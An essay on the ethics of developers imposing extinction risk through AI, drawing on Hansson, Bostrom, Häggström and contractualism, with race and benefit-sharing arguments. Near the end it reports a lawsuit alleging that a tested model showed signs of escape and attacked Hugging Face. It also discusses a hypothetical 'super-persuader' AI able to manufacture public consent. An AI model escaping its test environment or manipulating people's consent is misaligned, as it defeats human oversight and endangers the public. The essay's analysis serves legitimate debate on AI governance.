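*Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes the people who decide whether to take a risk, the people who benefit from it and the people who are exposed to it. A mountaineer is all three. When a company launches an advanced AI, a few executives decide and eight billion people are exposed. The paper also borrows the idea of "domination" from political theory for cases where someone suffers from a decision about AI without having a say in it. A company could choose the best possible launch date for everyone and still dominate them in this sense.

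### Adding up the benefits

One view is that a company may impose a risk if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. The launch easily passes this test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,330 (95% of 1,400). But it would also cause an expected 400 million deaths (5% of eight billion). A supporter of this view would reply that all these people will die of something anyway, so we should count years of life instead of deaths.

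The view does not automatically favour launching today, since waiting might be better. In Bostrom's simple timing model, if the aim is to benefit people alive now, the company should launch at once, because the 5% risk is already well below the acceptable 18.6%. If the aim is humanity's survival and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, it should wait about 16 years. Whether anyone agreed to the risk makes no difference in either case.

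The usual argument for maximising expected benefits is that it gives the best results in the long run. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examines this argument using the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance variation averages out, and a compulsory rule will save about a hundred people a year. Chance variation can't average out over a single AI launch that might kill everyone, so the long-run argument gives no reason to rely on expected benefits in that case, though this doesn't prove that relying on them is wrong.

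Hansson also objects that averages don't show who bears the risk. He imagines a factory with a gas leak, where the manager can either send in a repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a risk of one in a thousand each. Sending the repairman would save about nine lives on average, but Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse to impose so high a risk on one person. A launch doesn't single anyone out like this, because everyone faces the same 5% risk, but it would still be unfair if only some people got the longer lives.

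### Asking permission

People who believe in a right not to be endangered would first ask whether the people at risk have consented. But almost everything we do endangers somebody slightly. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. If every probability counts, nobody may drive through a town. Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who believe in such rights can hardly oppose AGI without hypocrisy, because building it only raises the possibility that people will die.

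The charge of hypocrisy is weak if the risk is 5%. Hansson found that most proposed limits for lethal risks lie between one in a million and one in 100,000, and hardly any are above one in 10,000. At 5%, the launch is 500 times as dangerous as a one-in-10,000 risk. He warned that such limits show what people accept, not what is acceptable, and no theory of rights gives an exact limit. But we can see that 5% is too high without knowing the exact limit.

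Some people would set a much higher limit for AI because it might protect humanity from other dangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström points out that such a limit is no use if it applies separately to every new model. At 2% per launch, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 launches, and at 5%, after 14.

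In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder argues that a rights-based ethics can settle which risks are acceptable. One way to make a serious risk acceptable is for the person at risk to agree to it. But if each of eight billion people could veto the launch of an advanced AI, one refusal would stop it. Häggström accepts that such a veto would amount to a ban, and that in the past it would have stopped most technological progress. He also cites Hansson's view that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out.

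Häggström therefore proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 critique of Bostrom, he called the consent of a solid majority of the world's people a reasonable minimum. This would be much better than leaving the decision to a few executives. But if 60% of people agreed, the other 3.2 billion would face the same risk of death as those who voted for it. A majority can make a policy legitimate, but it is much less clear that a majority can give up someone else's right to life.

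People who are dying now could object that they never consented to a ban either. Someone who believes in rights would usually answer that failing to rescue a person is less serious than endangering one. That answer is plausible when a company has an ordinary drug to sell, but it is harder to accept if the ban would deprive hundreds of millions of people of their only chance of a longer life.

AI could also make consent worthless. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If a company had such a system, winning a referendum would be weak evidence that the public had really consented. The vote would have to take place before the system existed, or at least without its help.

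### Could anyone reasonably object?

Contractualists try to respect each person without giving everyone a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they do this by treating people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. In the best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf and cannot combine their complaints. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So nobody may kill a man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because death is far worse for him than discomfort is for any one of them.

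Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses ten million people who live under flight paths, never fly and each have a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. "Ex ante" contractualists would permit flying because the risk to each person beforehand is only a small burden. "Ex post" contractualists consider how things will turn out. About ten people will be injured, and any of them could object to the full injury, so on this view flying is wrong unless the victims get enough compensation.

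The launch does not fit this example neatly, because there is a 95% chance that nobody dies and so the company cannot foresee a victim in the way an airline can. Endörfer suggests that in such cases even ex post contractualists might discount the harm by its probability. Oddly, a risk that will certainly injure ten people can then be harder to justify than one that will probably injure nobody but might kill everyone. Contractualists cannot fix this by counting eight billion deaths as worse than one, because they don't add up different people's complaints. They could, however, let each person object to the end of humanity as a loss in its own right.

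Comparing burdens may even favour the launch. A healthy twenty-year-old with 60 years left would lose three of them on average if the company went ahead, while a patient with a month to live would lose a 95% chance of survival if it didn't. The patient's burden is heavier, and since different people's complaints aren't added together, one such patient's complaint outweighs those of any number of healthy people.

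A contractualist could resist this in two ways. The first uses Yunmeng Cai's condition, quoted by Endörfer, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower risk would bring a similar benefit. If ordinary medical research could save the patient, the company would have no excuse for launching. The second uses Rahul Kumar's distinction, also reported by Endörfer, between objecting to the consequences of an act and objecting to the act itself. People might object to a stranger gambling with their lives whatever the odds. I find this objection more important, but contractualists would have to explain why it doesn't also rule out driving.

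Hansson's own proposal combines rights with mutual benefit. He begins with a right not to be put at risk and tries out conditions under which others may override it. The table applies four of these conditions to driving and to the launch.

| A person may be put at risk only if ... | Driving | The 5% launch |
|---|---|---|
| the total benefits are greater than the risk | Allowed | Allowed |
| her own benefits are greater than the risk | Forbidden, because strangers' driving does nothing for her | Allowed if she gets the longer life and wants it |
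| the risk belongs to a social system that works to her advantage | Allowed, because she may drive too | Allowed on the same condition |
| that system is also equitable | Allowed if its benefits are fairly shared | Allowed only if the gains are fairly shared |

Hansson favours the last condition. It does not rule out the launch, which could benefit each person far more than other people's driving does. But good average results are no longer enough, and the company needs a reason it could give each person for exposing her to the risk. A woman who wants only an ordinary lifespan gains little from the launch and could lose everything. The company would also have to explain why it would not wait a year for a lower risk.

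### What does the public accept?

Polls suggest that most people would not agree to the launch. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is "demonstrably safe and controllable", and they report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this finding. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and about 60% supported a six-month pause.

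The poll's wording limits what we can conclude, because "demonstrably safe" sets no level of risk and is easy to agree with. The results don't show how people would answer if told that waiting might mean they or their parents miss out on a cure. More people supported the pause than worried about extinction, so many supporters probably had other reasons, such as concern about jobs or misinformation. The institute also campaigns for a ban, which is another reason to look for polls by others.

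A more useful question would state both sides of the gamble: "Would you accept a 5% chance that everyone dies next year in return for a 95% chance that you could live for centuries?" Pollsters could vary the numbers and ask again with a ten-year delay as an alternative. Answers might still depend heavily on wording, because people have trouble imagining either outcome.

Even so, showing that people haven't consented is easier than showing that they have. Few people would call a system with a 5% risk of killing everyone demonstrably safe, so the 64% figure is fair evidence that most Americans would object. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so a company that wanted Häggström's worldwide majority would also have to ask people in other countries.

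### Would someone less careful build it anyway?

Developers cannot say they didn't know about the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, two to five times the risk in the example. Both men and Demis Hassabis signed that year's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies continued to develop it.

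The most common justification is that the technology will come whatever one company does. In 2019, Altman said that "technology happens because it is possible". A more careful form of the argument has four premises:

1. If our company does not build superintelligence, a rival will.
2. The rival's launch would be more dangerous than ours.
3. Our taking part lowers the total risk.
4. A company may put people at risk if this lowers the total risk they face.

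If all four are true, the company may go ahead. The third does not follow from the first two. Suppose our system has a 5% risk of catastrophe and the rival's has 10%, and that if we take part, each company is equally likely to finish first.

| Situation | Total risk if we stay out | Total risk if we take part |
|---|---|---|
| The rival will certainly build, and only the first launch matters | 10% | 7.5% |
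| The rival has a 50% chance of building, and only the first launch matters | 5% | 6.25% |
| Both companies launch, and either system can cause a catastrophe | 10% | 14.5% |
| Competition makes both hurry, raising the risks to 8% and 14% | 10% | 11% |

The argument succeeds only in the first row. If only the first launch matters and nobody hurries, we need to be more than two-thirds sure that the rival will build. The argument is therefore strongest for a careful company that joins a race already at full speed and whose success would stop others from launching something worse. It is weakest for a company that starts a race or is far ahead in one.

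Every competitor can use the same argument. Häggström describes how DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Several of them could be right, because each only needs to be more careful than whoever would otherwise win. But the least careful company is wrong, and its executives probably believe the argument too. These founders turned one project into four, which is some evidence that acting on the argument speeds up the race that is supposed to justify it.

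The first premise is also partly self-fulfilling. Each company treats its rivals' plans as fixed, though the rivals are reacting to it. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and insists that explaining the behaviour does not excuse it. When people bring up China, he replies that Chinese leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world. Roussel and colleagues' model gives this some support, since in it a state that is sufficiently afraid of losing control will pause in its own interest.

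The fourth premise raises a question about complicity. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm. Someone who counts only consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the importance of George doing the work himself. If a careful company puts people at risk, they might similarly accept that a rival would have been worse and still hold the company responsible for what it did.

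Williams' example does not show that George must refuse, and a company that really lowers the total risk has a serious case. But, as Hansson suggests, a right can be overridden without being cancelled, so a developer that relies on this argument still owes something to the people it endangers. At a minimum, it should tell them how large it thinks the risk is, support rules that would bind both it and its rivals, and stop if its rivals stop.

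In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise fits well with the argument for joining the race only to keep out someone worse, since that argument gives a company no reason to race against someone just as good. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

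### Who should share in the gains?

If people may be put at risk only for their own benefit, developers have to make sure the benefits reach them. In 2003, Bostrom already treated a superintelligence that served only its makers as one way development could fail, alongside one with badly designed goals. He argued for sharing the benefits mainly on the grounds of how little its makers would have to give up.

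Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn later added an argument from fairness. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk, so she should also get a share of the benefits. They generalised this as a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm because they would be dead.

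Endörfer argues that an airline would be callous if it paid everyone under a flight path 50 cents in advance and then gave nothing to a farmer who lost an arm. It should instead pay the farmer the full $500,000. The usual approach of compensating people after they are harmed can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Compensation for a launch that risks extinction therefore has to come beforehand, or out of the gains if the launch succeeds. Endörfer's point still applies to lesser disasters, such as an AI failure that killed a million people and injured many more.

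The company could compensate people for the risk without giving them much. A 5% risk of death reduces the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left by two years. A treatment that added about 2.1 years to her life after a successful launch would make up for this. The company could give everyone those 2.1 years and reserve the 1,400-year lives for its shareholders without lowering anyone's life expectancy. Hansson's requirement of an equitable system would rule this out.

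Bostrom and colleagues proposed two standards for sharing:

- "Universal benefit" means that everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets some share.
- "Epsilon-magnanimity" means that any widely acceptable goal gets support if it would take only a minute fraction of total resources. Epsilon is the mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity.

They calculated that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other services.

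Bostrom and colleagues also argued for sharing on grounds of self-interest. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would rather be sure of a comfortable life than have a small chance of owning everything, so they should want to agree now on how to divide the gains. This argument weakens as the winner becomes clearer, because a company with a large lead and its government have less reason to insure themselves against losing.

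In 2020, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere proposed the Windfall Clause, a way to make such an agreement binding. A company would promise in advance to donate a substantial part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1% of the world's total output, which in 2017 would have been about $810 billion a year. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because profits on that scale are unlikely. But the clause covers only money. A company might use a superintelligence to gain power without reporting such a profit, and its government might seize the system before any payment fell due.

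Governments may be the larger obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's, and that the most powerful systems will probably be built for states that want more international influence. A donation clause in a company's contract would do little for the girl in Azerbaijan if another country's army controlled the system.

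A developer can change its commitments. OpenAI, for example, once limited its first investors' returns to a hundred times what they had put in, and anything above that would have gone to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit when it reorganised in October 2025, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. That stake could be worth a great deal to charity, but the foundation's board chooses who benefits, and people exposed to the risk have no claim on the money.

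### Stated duties and practice

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, the first survey of its kind, identified 45 AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017. The stated aim of most projects was to benefit humanity or advance knowledge, but most were not working on AGI safety. The institute's 2020 update counted 72 projects.

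Many of those projects were small and posed little danger at the time, so their neglect of safety was less serious than it sounds. In 2026 a handful of companies matter most, and all of them work on safety. The problem now is that they acknowledge obligations to people they do not consult. OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests first, and the beneficiaries of a trust can normally sue a trustee who fails to do so. Humanity cannot sue OpenAI in this way. The operating company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

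Häggström sees the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as an uncomfortable precedent for AI development. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, but their written report, which came after the test, ended by calling further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 similarly concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but added that more research was needed. OpenAI released the model anyway. Both judgements turned out to be right, but in neither case had the decision-makers asked the people who would have died if they were wrong.

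### A duty in law

Governments may have a duty of their own to protect people from AI developers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, based on the human right to life, on which all other rights depend. It also notes that human rights law permits the use of AI and may sometimes favour it, for example to fight outbreaks of disease. The right to life can therefore support both caution and progress. This right binds states more directly than companies, so a person at risk would usually have to complain about her government's failure to act.

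California is testing in court what a developer owes directly to the public. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, after leaving out or removing the safeguards it puts on its public products. He also alleges that the company missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

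Bonta's two main legal claims are that OpenAI misled people about its safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers or interferes with the public at large. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

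Pusateri's reply resembles the argument that someone else would do it anyway, and it has the same weakness. If every company takes the same risk, that is a reason for common rules, but it does not entitle any of them to take it. OpenAI could make a better defence by showing that its precautions were reasonable given what it knew in July.

The nuisance claim matters more for the ethics of risk, because the public did not agree to the tests and most people suffered no harm from them. If the court accepts it, developers in California could owe the public a legal duty while testing a model, before they sell it. The court is unlikely to decide how large a risk of extinction is acceptable. But an order to change dangerous practices would take effect before a disaster, when it could still protect the people in the 5% case, to whom damages would be useless.
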